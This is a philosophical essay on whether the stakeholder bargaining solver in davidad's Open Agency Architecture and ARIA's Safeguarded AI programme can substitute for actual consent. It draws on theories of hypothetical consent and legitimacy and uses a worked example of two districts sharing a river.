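# Stakeholder Bargaining as a Substitute for Consent in the Open Agency Architecture

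## How the Open Agency Architecture uses bargaining

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a design for a very powerful AI system. People supply the goals, a formal model of the world predicts the results of each possible plan, and a calculation picks a compromise between people who want different things. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes under the name davidad, proposed it in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The proposal later grew into Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Much of the design concerns the world model and the proofs that a plan is safe. The compromise raises the legitimacy question of whether people must accept a deal that a computer worked out for them, as they might have to accept one they made themselves.

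Dalrymple wanted a system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without adding catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could build an AI that does irreversible damage, up to human extinction. Ending it would take an intervention large enough to change the course of the world, which AI safety researchers call a pivotal process. Nobody could opt out of its effects, so it matters greatly whose wishes guide it.

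Dalrymple wants a formal property that, if it holds, conservatively limits some of the worst outcomes and leaves everyone some minimum, such as enough resources for their previous standard of living. In this respect the goal is more modest than coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that. Meeting the modest goal could give people time to work on the harder one.

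### One decision, from agenda to deployment

In a hypothetical case, two districts that share a river must decide whether an AI system should run their water supply. (*A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple's August 2023 follow-up, mentions supplying clean water as the sort of bounded job the system could do besides preventing catastrophes.) The districts' representatives start with an agenda-setting system, software that helps them agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.

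AI services called modellers then write the world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, including rainfall, pumps, demand and anything that could go wrong. Humans supply ideas and review the result, much as programmers review each other's code, and a version-control system records who has approved which piece. The model uses a range of sets of probabilities rather than a single set, in a formalism called infra-Bayesianism, so a plan has to work even under the worst set in the range. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), a walkthrough that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie expect a sufficient model of the real world to be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history.

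Other AI services, called elicitors, help each district express its preferences in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors act as adversaries, looking for scenarios that satisfy every preference the district has listed so far but that its people would hate. The district can then revise its list. When the world model changes, the preferences that refer to it also need updating.

Once the model and preferences are in place, training produces a set of candidate policies. A policy is a complete rule for what the AI system does in each situation. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error inside the simulated world, finds policies that do well under different weightings of the preferences, so one policy may favour the upstream district and another the downstream one. A simulator gives the learning algorithm pessimistic versions of events. A model checker, a program that proves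 statements about other systems, has to establish bounds on how badly a policy could do.

Now the bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder, meaning each party whose preferences went in. The technical name for this worth is utility, a number that is higher the more a party values an outcome. Every party has its own scale, and a 6 for one district is neither more nor less than a 6 for the other. Some made-up numbers for the river:

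| | Upstream district | Downstream district |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 5 | 5 |
| Policy A | 9 | 4 |
| Policy B | 7 | 6 |
| Policy C | 6 | 6 |

Policy B is a Pareto improvement on no deployment because it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Policy A is not, however much the upstream district gains, because the downstream district loses a point. Policy C is also a Pareto improvement on no deployment, but it is wasteful, since B gives the upstream district more and the downstream district no less. Economists call a policy Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, so a Pareto-optimal policy can leave somebody worse off than no deployment would.

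In Dalrymple's 2022 post, the solver selects a "Pareto-optimal bargaining solution", with randomisation from a public source such as drand, a service that publishes random numbers anyone can check. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one achievable outcome, given what the parties would get without a deal. If the no-deal outcome is "no deployment", the standard rules exclude policy A. But the 2022 description of the solver does not specify a no-deal outcome, and Pareto-optimality alone does not prevent a party from ending up like the downstream district under A.

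The stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and they decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it. A deployed policy runs for a limited time and delegates tasks to narrower policies with shorter limits. Dalrymple proposes a shutdown timer to enforce the limit. The system's reward function counts nothing that happens after the timer expires, so the system has no incentive to persuade anyone to override it, and the stakeholders can change course when the time is up. Accounts differ widely on how long a party that dislikes the bargain would have to wait. Dalrymple suggested that the founding coalition might set "some number of decades" for the top-level policy, while Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example.

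### What people state and what the model computes

Some approaches to AI alignment have the system infer from people's behaviour what they want. Dalrymple proposes to rely mainly on dialogue in words, which the elicitors tie to a representation of preferences that humans can read and check. Replying to a commenter who wanted to start with simpler worlds, he described a division of labour: forecasters build models that map actions to outcomes, and a broader group of stakeholders define how much each outcome is worth to them. The solver chains the two maps together. If uᵢ(x) is the value that stakeholder i puts on an outcome x, then the worth of a policy π to that stakeholder is

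Uᵢ(π) = E[uᵢ(x) | π],

the average of uᵢ over the outcomes that the world model predicts for π, each weighted by its probability. (A range of probabilities yields a range of averages, and Dalrymple does not specify which of them enters the bargain.)

The stakeholder supplies uᵢ and the model estimates the consequences, so an error in either makes Uᵢ wrong. The downstream district may describe its wishes perfectly and still get an inaccurate Uᵢ because the model misjudged droughts. The adversarial elicitors do need some idea of what people would hate, but their guesses prompt questions for the stakeholder rather than entering the calculation directly. The solver does not predict whether anyone would accept a policy. It calculates that policy B is worth 6 to the downstream district, but showing that the district would accept B, or would be unreasonable to refuse it, requires a separate argument.

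Dalrymple thinks dialogue is enough because success at this stage "does not require loading very much of human values". Kolly and Segerie relay his example that people don't need a deep understanding of music to be confident that their hearing is safe if they keep the sound level below 80 decibels. This argument is persuasive for safety limits, but it helps the bargaining solver much less, because the solver has to compare all the safe policies from every party's point of view. Dividing a concert programme between two listeners takes a fair amount of knowledge about their taste in music. How much detail the bargain needs depends on how much remains to bargain over once the safety limits are in place, which Dalrymple leaves open.

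### A political bargain in place of outer alignment

One of Kolly and Segerie's high-level criticisms of the plan is headed "Political bargain in place of outer alignment". Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that captures what people really want. Instead of solving this problem, the OAA has stakeholders negotiate over the desiderata. A solver makes the final choice, and the resulting system carries out a pivotal process.

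They expect the negotiation to be politically difficult, and they leave four questions open: who the stakeholders would be, how to represent them, how much weight each would get, and how to evaluate each one's gains and losses in each scenario. They hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that the adversarial testing would weed out harmful demands, but they call the robustness of the whole approach uncertain.

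In the discussion under his 2022 post, Dalrymple wrote that he wouldn't object to the charge that the design would "route around the central problem", if the central problem is to build a system that humanity would happily defer to forever. He called the plan a compromise motivated by short timelines and slow theoretical progress. The drawbacks of using a negotiated objective instead of a correct one remain in dispute. A negotiated objective can still be bad, so the safety limits have to catch the disastrous cases. It also requires that the parties had a proper say in it, which a correct objective might not. The solver can't ensure this, because it needs a list of parties, their weights and a way to measure their gains before it can compute anything. Whoever settles Kolly and Segerie's four questions has therefore shaped the bargain before it begins.

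### What became of the bargain after 2022

*A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023) gives the fullest explanation of why the design includes bargaining. Its Problem 13 is an ethical obligation to propose pivotal processes that come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", both by the citizens' own standards and from a depersonalised view of their well-being. Dalrymple adds the practical reason that engineers and governments need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals. He proposes accepting differing models and specifications from all stakeholders and searching for a Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over a random dictator policy.

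This sets a higher bar than the 2022 post, which required the new strategy to be a Pareto improvement for a coalition large enough to implement it, rather than for all citizens. "As close as possible" still allows some citizens to end up worse off, and the obligation concerns how citizens fare, not whether they agree. The list mentions agreement under another problem, where Dalrymple writes that countries will have to negotiate the objectives of a pivotal process and agree on them internationally. Asked whether the mathematics would be ready, he called the OAA a research agenda and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time.

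By early 2024 Dalrymple was a programme director at ARIA, where he published his programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). That March he added a note to the 2022 post calling it largely outdated. He wrote that he had stopped using "OAA" as a proper noun but still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. The thesis is about a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether another AI system stays within agreed limits, and its first demonstrations were planned for narrow fields such as electricity grids and clinical trials. The larger hope was still that governments would see a safe route to advanced AI and agree to follow it. Bargaining now takes up only part of a sentence about "sociotechnical integration", whose teams would suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions", organise deliberation about acceptable risks and make go/no-go decisions about deployments. Dalrymple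 includes this work because, he argues, a recipe for AI systems that provably obey arbitrary specifications is dangerous if the people affected had too little influence on the specifications.

In October, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" as an open problem, although Dalrymple had listed the Nash solution as the answer a year earlier. Applicants were to find out which mechanisms could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences.

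In November 2025, for reasons unrelated to bargaining, ARIA dropped the programme's planned machine-learning phase and widened the toolkit for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities by default.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out version 2.0 of the thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and she redirects the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, while keeping the bargaining research. She wants ways to aggregate preferences even where information about them is "partial or partially uncertain". If the sociotechnical work succeeds, the specifications should reflect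 something "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

Those two phrases mark a shift from the 2022 proposal. Dalrymple's stakeholders state their preferences, and the uncertainty is about the world. Ammann also allows for uncertainty about the preferences, so somebody has to fill the gaps. Her standard of success is an endorsement that people "would" give after reflection, but may never have given. The applications have meanwhile become much smaller than a pivotal process that binds everyone on Earth. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page announces £22 million for eight projects on whether AI can help to prove production software and hardware secure.

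Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor, but he has given up the political premise of the original bargain. He no longer thinks global coordination around safe AI use is plausible, according to the description of a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He now sees the crucial question as whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared notions of good and form defensive coalitions, though he still regards verified software and proof infrastructure as essential. In 2023 he had placed the bargain within an international negotiation over the objectives of a pivotal process, which does not obviously fit his current view. A list of what each stakeholder asked for also matters less if AI systems can recognise the good for themselves.

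### What the funded researchers have published

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on sociotechnical integration lists six funded teams. Markus Brill leads one of them, Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI), which uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Dalrymple had sought out that field from the start. Heitzig (2024), in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, told a mailing list of social choice researchers that Dalrymple was interested in working with them. Heitzig later joined the ASPAI team.

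Two 2026 papers co-authored by ASPAI members study acceptance, and neither computes a bargaining solution. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to. Each person assigns a utility to every option and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The output is a list of permitted options, which may be empty, and a later process chooses among them. An option can be excluded because too few people approve of it, because it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or because a clearly better one is available.

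Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, their preferred rule for protecting minorities, a group's power to block an option depends on the ratio of objectors to approvers. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 approve of an option and the other 20 do not. The ratio is 20/80, or a quarter, so the 20 can block the option if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than three quarters of all the options. In general, a group of s people out of n can force the exclusion of a share s/(n − s) of the options, however the others vote. Small groups can block little more than their proportional share, and a group of half the population can block everything.

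Dong and colleagues also ran simpler rules on existing data, including 60 test cases that they built from a survey on who should receive donated kidneys. In 37 of the 60, majority approval let through at least one option that a minority could have blocked with only a proportional veto. A rule that compares average utility with the average threshold for approval did so in 27. An option can therefore have high total utility and still give a cohesive group good grounds for complaint. The analysis assumes that people report their views truthfully, and Dong and colleagues leave open what happens when people don't.

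Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, set a stricter test: everyone must accept. Each party has a minimum standard, for instance the value to it of the system already in use, and answers only yes or no to proposed lotteries over the options. The algorithm either finds a lottery that all parties accept or establishes that none exists. Since each party measures proposals only against its own minimum, nobody has to compare one party's utility with another's. Their example has three parties and three options:

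| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Party 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Party 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Each option on its own falls below at least one party's minimum. But all three parties accept a lottery that gives the options probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%, because its expected values for them are 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32. This is why letting a bargaining solver randomise is attractive. However, 85% of the time the lottery will produce an option that party 3 would have turned down. When a lottery routes traffic between two models, one of the uses Choo and colleagues have in mind, the results average out over many requests. There is no such averaging when a single draw decides which policy governs the next few decades.

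Questioning the parties also takes more work as their number grows. Choo and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that always gets the answer right, the number of questions in the worst case must grow at least in proportion to the number of parties. A well-designed algorithm can ask most parties only a few questions, but it cannot question just a sample of them. This is manageable for a safety board with a dozen members but impractical for "all citizens". Dalrymple's solver avoids the problem by asking no one anything between the elicitors' dialogue and the final review.

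## Actual consent, hypothetical consent and predicted preferences

The solver asks no one, but it could still return a policy that everybody would have agreed to. Getting from there to a right to deploy the policy takes an argument with five premises:

1. The listed stakeholders are the people whose agreement matters.
2. The system knows what each policy is worth to each of them.
3. The chosen policy benefits each of them and divides the gains fairly.
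4. So each of them would accept it if informed and reasonable.
5. What people would accept has the authority of what they have accepted.

If all of this holds, whoever deploys the policy has the same right to do so as if every stakeholder had said yes.

This argument is a reconstruction. Dalrymple does not claim that the fair Pareto improvements he asks for in *A list of core AI safety problems* amount to consent. He also wants some actual agreement, from countries on the objectives and from stakeholders in the final review that his 2022 post describes. But most people on Earth would take part in neither, and the design offers them a fair Pareto improvement instead. To argue that these people have no complaint, one needs something like the fifth premise.

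A commenter under Dalrymple's list illustrated the complaint with Steve, an individual with no special influence over the project. An AI system that does what a group wants will adopt preferences about Steve that he has no meaningful influence over. The commenter feared that these preferences would be terrible. Suppose instead that they are excellent, so that the first four premises are true. In the river case, policy B is worth 6 to the downstream district, compared with 5 for no deployment, the split is fair, and an informed and reasonable district would accept it. The remaining question is whether it matters that nobody has asked the district about B.

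### What a yes does

When a person lends out her car, she gives up a claim, so driving it away is no longer theft. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes this as the exercise of a normative power. By consenting, people make it permissible for others to touch them or use their property, and by promising, they create duties for themselves. If the owner complains later, her permission is enough to answer her, and nobody has to show that lending the car was a good idea.

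Contracts work the same way. Dworkin points out in *The Original Position* (1973) that a contract is a strong reason for holding people to its terms even if one of them miscalculated his own interest. A computed bargain provides such a reason only if the calculation is correct. If policy B turns out to be worth only 4 to the downstream district, the bargain no longer gives any reason to hold the district to that policy.

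Consent is also something that the person does. A district that tells an elicitor how much it minds a low river in August has described its preferences but hasn't consented to anything, just as a couple who describe their dream house to an estate agent haven't bought one. Better elicitors would produce better descriptions, but even a perfect description of the district's preferences wouldn't be consent.

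A person who actually consents could also have said no. Often she can change her mind later. A patient may stop a course of treatment halfway through, though someone who has signed a contract usually has to honour it. Under the OAA's shutdown timer, a single district that regrets the bargain has to wait until the policy expires and then persuade the others.

All this makes consent attractive to political philosophers, but hardly anyone has ever agreed to obey a state. Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent" and notes that the usual attempts to broaden the concept, such as tacit or hypothetical consent, have seemed untrue to the core idea of willing consent. The OAA would have the same problem, but with a larger population.

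### Justification and legitimacy

Someone might tell the downstream district that B is good for it, fair, and better than every alternative. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, would call this a justification, which he distinguishes from legitimacy. He is writing about states. Justifying a kind of state means showing the anarchist that such a state is morally acceptable and better for people than having no state. A state is legitimate towards a particular person if it has the right to impose duties on her, to have her comply, and to coerce her if she doesn't. Simmons follows Locke in thinking that this right has to come from something that happened between the state and that person, with consent as the clearest example.

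Simmons compares the state to a business. A business can be efficient, useful and scrupulously fair to its customers without having any right to bill somebody who never signed up, since people may pass up good bargains. He doubts that even a state that benefited everyone would gain a right to direct them, because we don't generally think that giving people unsolicited benefits earns anyone such a right. The same reasoning applies to Pareto improvements. B leaves the downstream district better off, which is a strong reason in its favour but doesn't give the operator a right over the district.

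Legitimacy in this sense can also differ from person to person. Suppose the upstream district has agreed to B and nobody has consulted the downstream one. The agreement doesn't change how good B is for either district, but the operator now has permission from the upstream district only.

(The word has weaker uses. In David Estlund's political theory, as Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, summarises it, a legitimate state is one that may permissibly issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. The power to create duties is something else, which Estlund calls authority. An operator with legitimacy but no authority could run the pumps according to policy B, while the downstream district would have no duty to follow the policy's instructions about its own wells.)

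A defender of the solver could answer that it works from each party's own stated preferences, not from anybody's general theory of the good. Simmons grants that an appeal to what a person ought to choose in light of her own interests and values is more personal than an appeal to what anyone ought to choose. But he thinks she may still experience it as an external and possibly paternalistic constraint, unlike her own past choice.

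Pareto improvements might also win the goodwill of engineers and governments, as Dalrymple hopes. That would help the project, but Simmons rejects theories that equate legitimacy with people's favourable attitudes, since a regime could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. A powerful AI system could be very good at indoctrination. Dalrymple expects his safety constraints to steer the search away from policies that propagandise people, but if those constraints failed, favourable attitudes would be weak evidence.

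Simmons's main opponent is Kant, who thought that everyone has a duty to leave the state of nature because nobody's rights are secure there. On this view, a person who stays outside injures the rest just by being a threat, so her consent isn't needed. The argument looks stronger in Dalrymple's acute risk period, when a single reckless project could kill everyone. Simmons replies to Kant that somebody who declines to join but respects other people's rights is a minor threat, and less of one than an evil member. That is true of Steve and the downstream district, but not of a laboratory about to train a catastrophically dangerous system. Other people may stop the laboratory in self-defence, without pretending that it agreed. But self-defence doesn't settle how two districts should share the gains from better pumps, so the parts of a policy that only prevent catastrophe need much less consent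 than the parts that the solver bargains over.

The calculation might still contribute to legitimacy. Simmons reads Locke as holding that people can't bind themselves to immoral arrangements, or to ones that leave them worse off than they would be with no state. If that is right, showing that B is a Pareto improvement helps to show that consent to B would be valid, though someone still has to give that consent.

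### Contracts that nobody made

Dworkin's essay is about *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which John Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. Rawls calls this situation the original position. Dworkin grants for the sake of argument that people in the original position would choose Rawls's principles. But he writes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and he asks why that choice should matter to those of us who have never been in that position.

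Ronald Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Telling him that he would have agreed to throw it in if asked before the game only dramatises the point that doing so is fair and sensible, which doesn't need a hypothetical agreement to support it.

Sometimes the hypothetical agreement doesn't even indicate fairness. Had the issue come up beforehand, the winning player might have agreed only because he badly wanted to play and the other player insisted. In that case he can reply that he is lucky nobody raised it. A party with few alternatives would accept many poor terms, so its hypothetical acceptance is weak evidence that a bargain is good. The five-premise argument avoids this problem by stipulating that the division is fair, but then its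 conclusion depends on that fairness rather than on the hypothetical agreement.

Timing is another problem. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. No court should make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday. The OAA's elicitors record preferences at one time, and the policy then runs for a week or for decades. If the downstream district would have accepted B in a wet year, before it understood what the policy does to farms in a dry one, that is no reason to hold it to B in the drought, though a signed agreement might have been.

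Dworkin also separates what is in somebody's interest before a race from what is in her interest afterwards. Before the race, it can be sensible to sell a ticket on an outsider for twice what it cost, but this doesn't make it fair to take the ticket for that price when the outsider is about to win. Similarly, if the solver randomises, a party can draw a policy that is worse for it than no deployment. A party that had agreed to the lottery would have to accept the result. The parties in Choo and colleagues' model do agree to their lottery, but Dalrymple's solver calculates only that the lottery had a good expected value, so a party that gets a bad draw can fairly object that it never agreed to take part.

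### Agreement as a way to display reasons

Rawls anticipated the question. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, he says the original position should matter to us because we do in fact accept the conditions built into it, or could be persuaded to by philosophical reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* accordingly treats it as Rawls's account of the moral point of view on justice, expressed as a general agreement. On this reading, the agreement is an orderly way to set out reasons, and nobody is bound by a promise that imaginary people made. A reader who rejects one of the conditions can therefore reject the result.

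The solver's output could serve the same purpose. A report to the stakeholders could set out what each party gets under B and why no available policy does better for one without doing worse for another. That would give everyone reasons to consider and a specific claim to dispute. It would be a less impressive display than Rawls's, however, because his parties don't know whether they are rich or talented, and so can't hold out for terms that favour the rich or the talented. The OAA's stakeholders know who they are, and the solver's output reflects whatever preferences and weights somebody has entered.

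Rawls's later principle of legitimacy, which Simmons quotes, applies to the essentials of a constitution, which all reasonable citizens might reasonably be expected to endorse. These essentials are also more general than policy B, so the principle would at most support a framework for running the system.

Rawls says that a just society comes as close as a society can to being a voluntary scheme. Simmons thinks Rawls is borrowing the appeal of voluntary choice without much interest in actual choice. Someone who meant it, he argues, would look for ways to make membership more voluntary, such as different classes of citizenship and practical help for people who want to emigrate. One can raise the same objection to the OAA. Nobody can opt out of efforts to prevent a global catastrophe, but a district could opt out of a water scheme, and a designer who valued consent would let people opt out wherever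 that is physically possible.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies this line of thought to AI. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that theorists should look for fair principles that "receive reflective endorsement" from people with very different moral beliefs, rather than try to identify the true morality and encode it. That way, nobody simply imposes their views on others. Such an endorsement would largely meet Simmons's standard if people actually gave it after reflection, but not if a theorist only expected them to, which is all that Ammann's standard requires.

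### Agreement among rational bargainers

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is closer to a bargaining solver. Gauthier's parties know their own interests and care only about those. He asks what terms of cooperation they would agree to if they bargained rationally, and argues that it is rational for each of them to keep to those terms as long as enough others do the same. The terms have authority because they benefit each party, so it doesn't matter much that the parties never actually bargained.

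If Gauthier is right, the downstream district has a good reason to go along with B, because it does better under a practice of keeping such bargains than under no cooperation. The solver could show the district this advantage in numbers. But the reason is one of self-interest, and a district that ignores it is being foolish, which is not normally grounds for coercion. The reason also lasts only as long as the advantage does, so it disappears in the cases where a signature would be most useful, such as after a bad draw or an error in the world model. Gauthier also restricts how the parties may have acquired their starting positions, which matters for threats and for the choice of a no-deal outcome.

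### When refusing is wrong

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) challenges the assumption that a refusal to consent always counts. People generally accept that consent can be void, for instance when the person was coerced or badly misinformed. Most also think that nobody can become a slave by agreeing to it, however sincerely. Estlund asks why refusal should be exempt from moral standards if consent has to meet them before it counts.

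In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe not to agree. If authority always required consent, Joe could escape hers by refusing. As Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this absurd. He concludes that Joe's refusal is null and that Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent. Her authority extends to some of her mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks they should secure the fresh water first, he should normally still get the bandages.

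Normative consent could justify authority in an AI emergency. Suppose that a competent body is running a policy to contain a dangerous system and needs people to follow instructions. Refusing to cooperate might be as wrong as Joe's refusal, and then it wouldn't free anyone from the body's authority. But the theory requires a duty to accept the authority of this particular body. If three coalitions each have a policy that would contain the danger, it is hard to see why refusing any one of them would be wrong.

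Normative consent also requires more than the fourth premise provides, because a reasonable person would accept many things that they could refuse without doing wrong. If the downstream district turns down B because it hopes for 7 instead of 6, it is haggling over a surplus, which isn't wrong. So normative consent might cover the safety limits, but it is unlikely to cover the division of the gains.

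Estlund describes a further limit to his argument, which is about the power to give orders. Even where it is wrong to refuse to let somebody touch you, he writes, they are normally not permitted to touch you unless you consent. Much of what an OAA policy does is physical, such as running pumps, moving water and changing the land that people live on. Where it acts on people and their property, it may resemble touching more than commanding.

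### Enoch's two kinds of autonomy

Enoch is the most sympathetic of these philosophers to hypothetical consent, and he starts by making Dworkin's second complaint more precise. Applied to the river, his "Transitivity Argument" goes like this:

1. Imposing B is permissible because the district would consent to it.
2. The district would consent because of certain reasons, such as a steadier supply in summer.
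3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So imposing B is permissible because of the steadier supply.
5. So the hypothetical consent does no work.

He accepts everything up to the fourth step and rejects the last. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same biological effect, then solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have agreed to a blood transfusion because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead whatever her reason would have been, then the fact that she would have agreed makes the transfusion permissible.

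The solver fits this reply well because it takes each party's values as given, regardless of why the district likes a steady supply. But the word "reasonable" in the fourth premise of the argument for computed bargains causes a problem. Enoch thinks the condition "had he been rational" may be more problematic than "had she been conscious", because asking what a rational citizen would accept may already be asking about the reasons. A defender could drop the word, but she would then have to let people turn down a good bargain for bad reasons, and premise 4 would often be false.

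For Enoch, whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. He identifies two concerns, both part of autonomy. One is non-alienation, which means living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means having the last word on what is one's own to decide. He illustrates the difference with patients who need a transfusion. Some would refuse because they are afraid of needles, and others because they are Christian Scientists whose faith forbids it.

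| | Fear of needles | Religious commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and refusing | A transfusion offends against sovereignty | It offends against sovereignty and non-alienation |
| Unconscious, would have refused | No serious problem | It offends against non-alienation |

The frightened patient may well wish he weren't frightened, while the Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal. So giving her a transfusion is an assault on her self, even if she never wakes up to object, but giving him one is not an assault on his.

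This is awkward for any method that represents a person by a utility function. If the two patients want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion, uᵢ is the same for both, and the solver would trade away the religious commitment as readily as the phobia. Elicitors could ask people which of their preferences they endorse and which they would rather be rid of. But the answers would have to be represented as something other than intensity, perhaps as limits on what the bargain may trade away.

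With that repair, hypothetical consent could be useful in the OAA. It could guide the choice of policies towards those that people wouldn't find alien to them, and it could help represent parties who can't speak for themselves. But it can't settle matters of sovereignty. In Enoch's example, his daughter sometimes withholds the salt at dinner out of concern for his health. None of his deep commitments are at stake, but it is his dinner, and if he insists on the salt, it makes no difference what he would have decided under other conditions. In a 2020 article, Enoch argues that an autonomous life is better for being autonomous, and that it is more autonomous the more control a person has over it. A policy that reshapes a region for decades affects much more of people's lives than the salt does.

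He thinks that political freedom is centrally about sovereignty. On his view, a dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deep commitments is still a dictatorship if they have no say, so he calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless". This quick step relies largely on the reader sharing his confidence that in politics we care about who decides. Somebody who cares only about how people fare will not share it, but she doesn't need the fifth premise either, because she can defend B as good for everyone without appealing to consent.

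### Patients who cannot answer

Dworkin and Enoch both accept that doctors may treat an unconscious patient without his actual consent. Dworkin argues that the patient's will was already inclined towards the transfusion at the time, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. The standard of substituted judgment in medical ethics is based on this idea. A relative or other surrogate is supposed to decide as the patient would have, rather than as the surrogate would like or thinks best.

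Surrogates are not very good at predicting patients' treatment preferences. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across about 19,500 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand. The researchers could check the predictions because the patients were able to answer, so the figure doesn't show how well surrogates predict the wishes of people in a coma.

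Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a computer-based patient preference predictor, which might be more accurate than surrogates. It would estimate what an incapacitated patient wants from what people with similar characteristics say they want, helping surrogates decide and easing their burden. Sharadin (2018) objected that this is naked statistical evidence, which courts are reluctant to use to convict a defendant just because most people in his position are guilty. Other critics objected that the predictor doesn't take into account the reasons the patient herself would have considered. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) replied that these worries about autonomy don't justify rejecting a tool that would get more patients the treatment they would have chosen.

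In response to critics, Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised preference predictor. A language model would learn from the patient's own data, such as her writings and health records, rather than from data about people like her. This answers much of the objection to relying on statistics about other people. But the model's output still isn't her decision, and it would be a mistake to treat something she once wrote to a friend as an instruction to her doctors.

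The OAA's elicitors are in a better position than any of these predictors, because stakeholders deliberately talk to them and can correct them. (How accurately AI systems can simulate particular people is a separate empirical question.) But the medical debate is about how best to guess what a patient who can't speak would want, and both sides assume that a patient who can speak will be asked.

### Patients who can

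If a doctor uses a predictor that is right about patients' preferences 99% of the time, and gives lucid patients transfusions without asking them, about one in a hundred will get the wrong treatment. A more accurate predictor would reduce these errors, but she would still be treating every patient without their consent.

Some of the hundred might not mind, but others would object to not being asked, even though they would have said yes. Enoch borrows a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. His preference about the book is separate from his preference about who decides. A system that recorded only his willingness to lend would correctly predict his answer but misjudge his reaction to not being asked. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, makes a related point about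 medicine. Most accounts of why patient choice matters focus on the act of choosing, as a way for patients to get the outcomes they want or to express their autonomy. Walker argues that these accounts overlook cases in which having the opportunity to choose is itself what matters.

One could include such preferences in uᵢ. If the downstream district cares about being asked, a policy imposed on it is worth less to it than the same policy adopted by agreement, perhaps 4 instead of 6. Adopting B without asking is then no longer a Pareto improvement on no deployment, and the solver should reject it. With an accurate model of people who care about consent, the solver would therefore recommend asking them.

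There are too many people and too many policies to ask everyone about every policy, and Choo and colleagues' result on the number of questions shows that this difficulty is real. But unlike the unconscious patient, the world's eight billion people can answer. It might be feasible to ask them a coarser question, such as whether they agree to a procedure, though that raises problems of its own.

Lack of time is a better excuse for acting without consent. Enoch discusses a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and doesn't share a language with the only person who knows about the danger, so she grabs him. He hasn't consented and is struggling, but he would agree if he knew about the bridge, and most people would think she acted rightly. The same excuse could apply to a policy that halts a dangerous project for a week while somebody explains the danger to everyone concerned, but not to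 one that runs for decades, because there would be enough time to explain the danger and ask for consent.

When the interpreter arrives, the man may hear about the bridge and still want to cross. There may be grounds for continuing to hold him, such as the people standing underneath, but nobody can still say that he would agree if he knew. The downstream district will be in the same position once it has read the report on policy B and voted against it.

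## Who counts as a stakeholder

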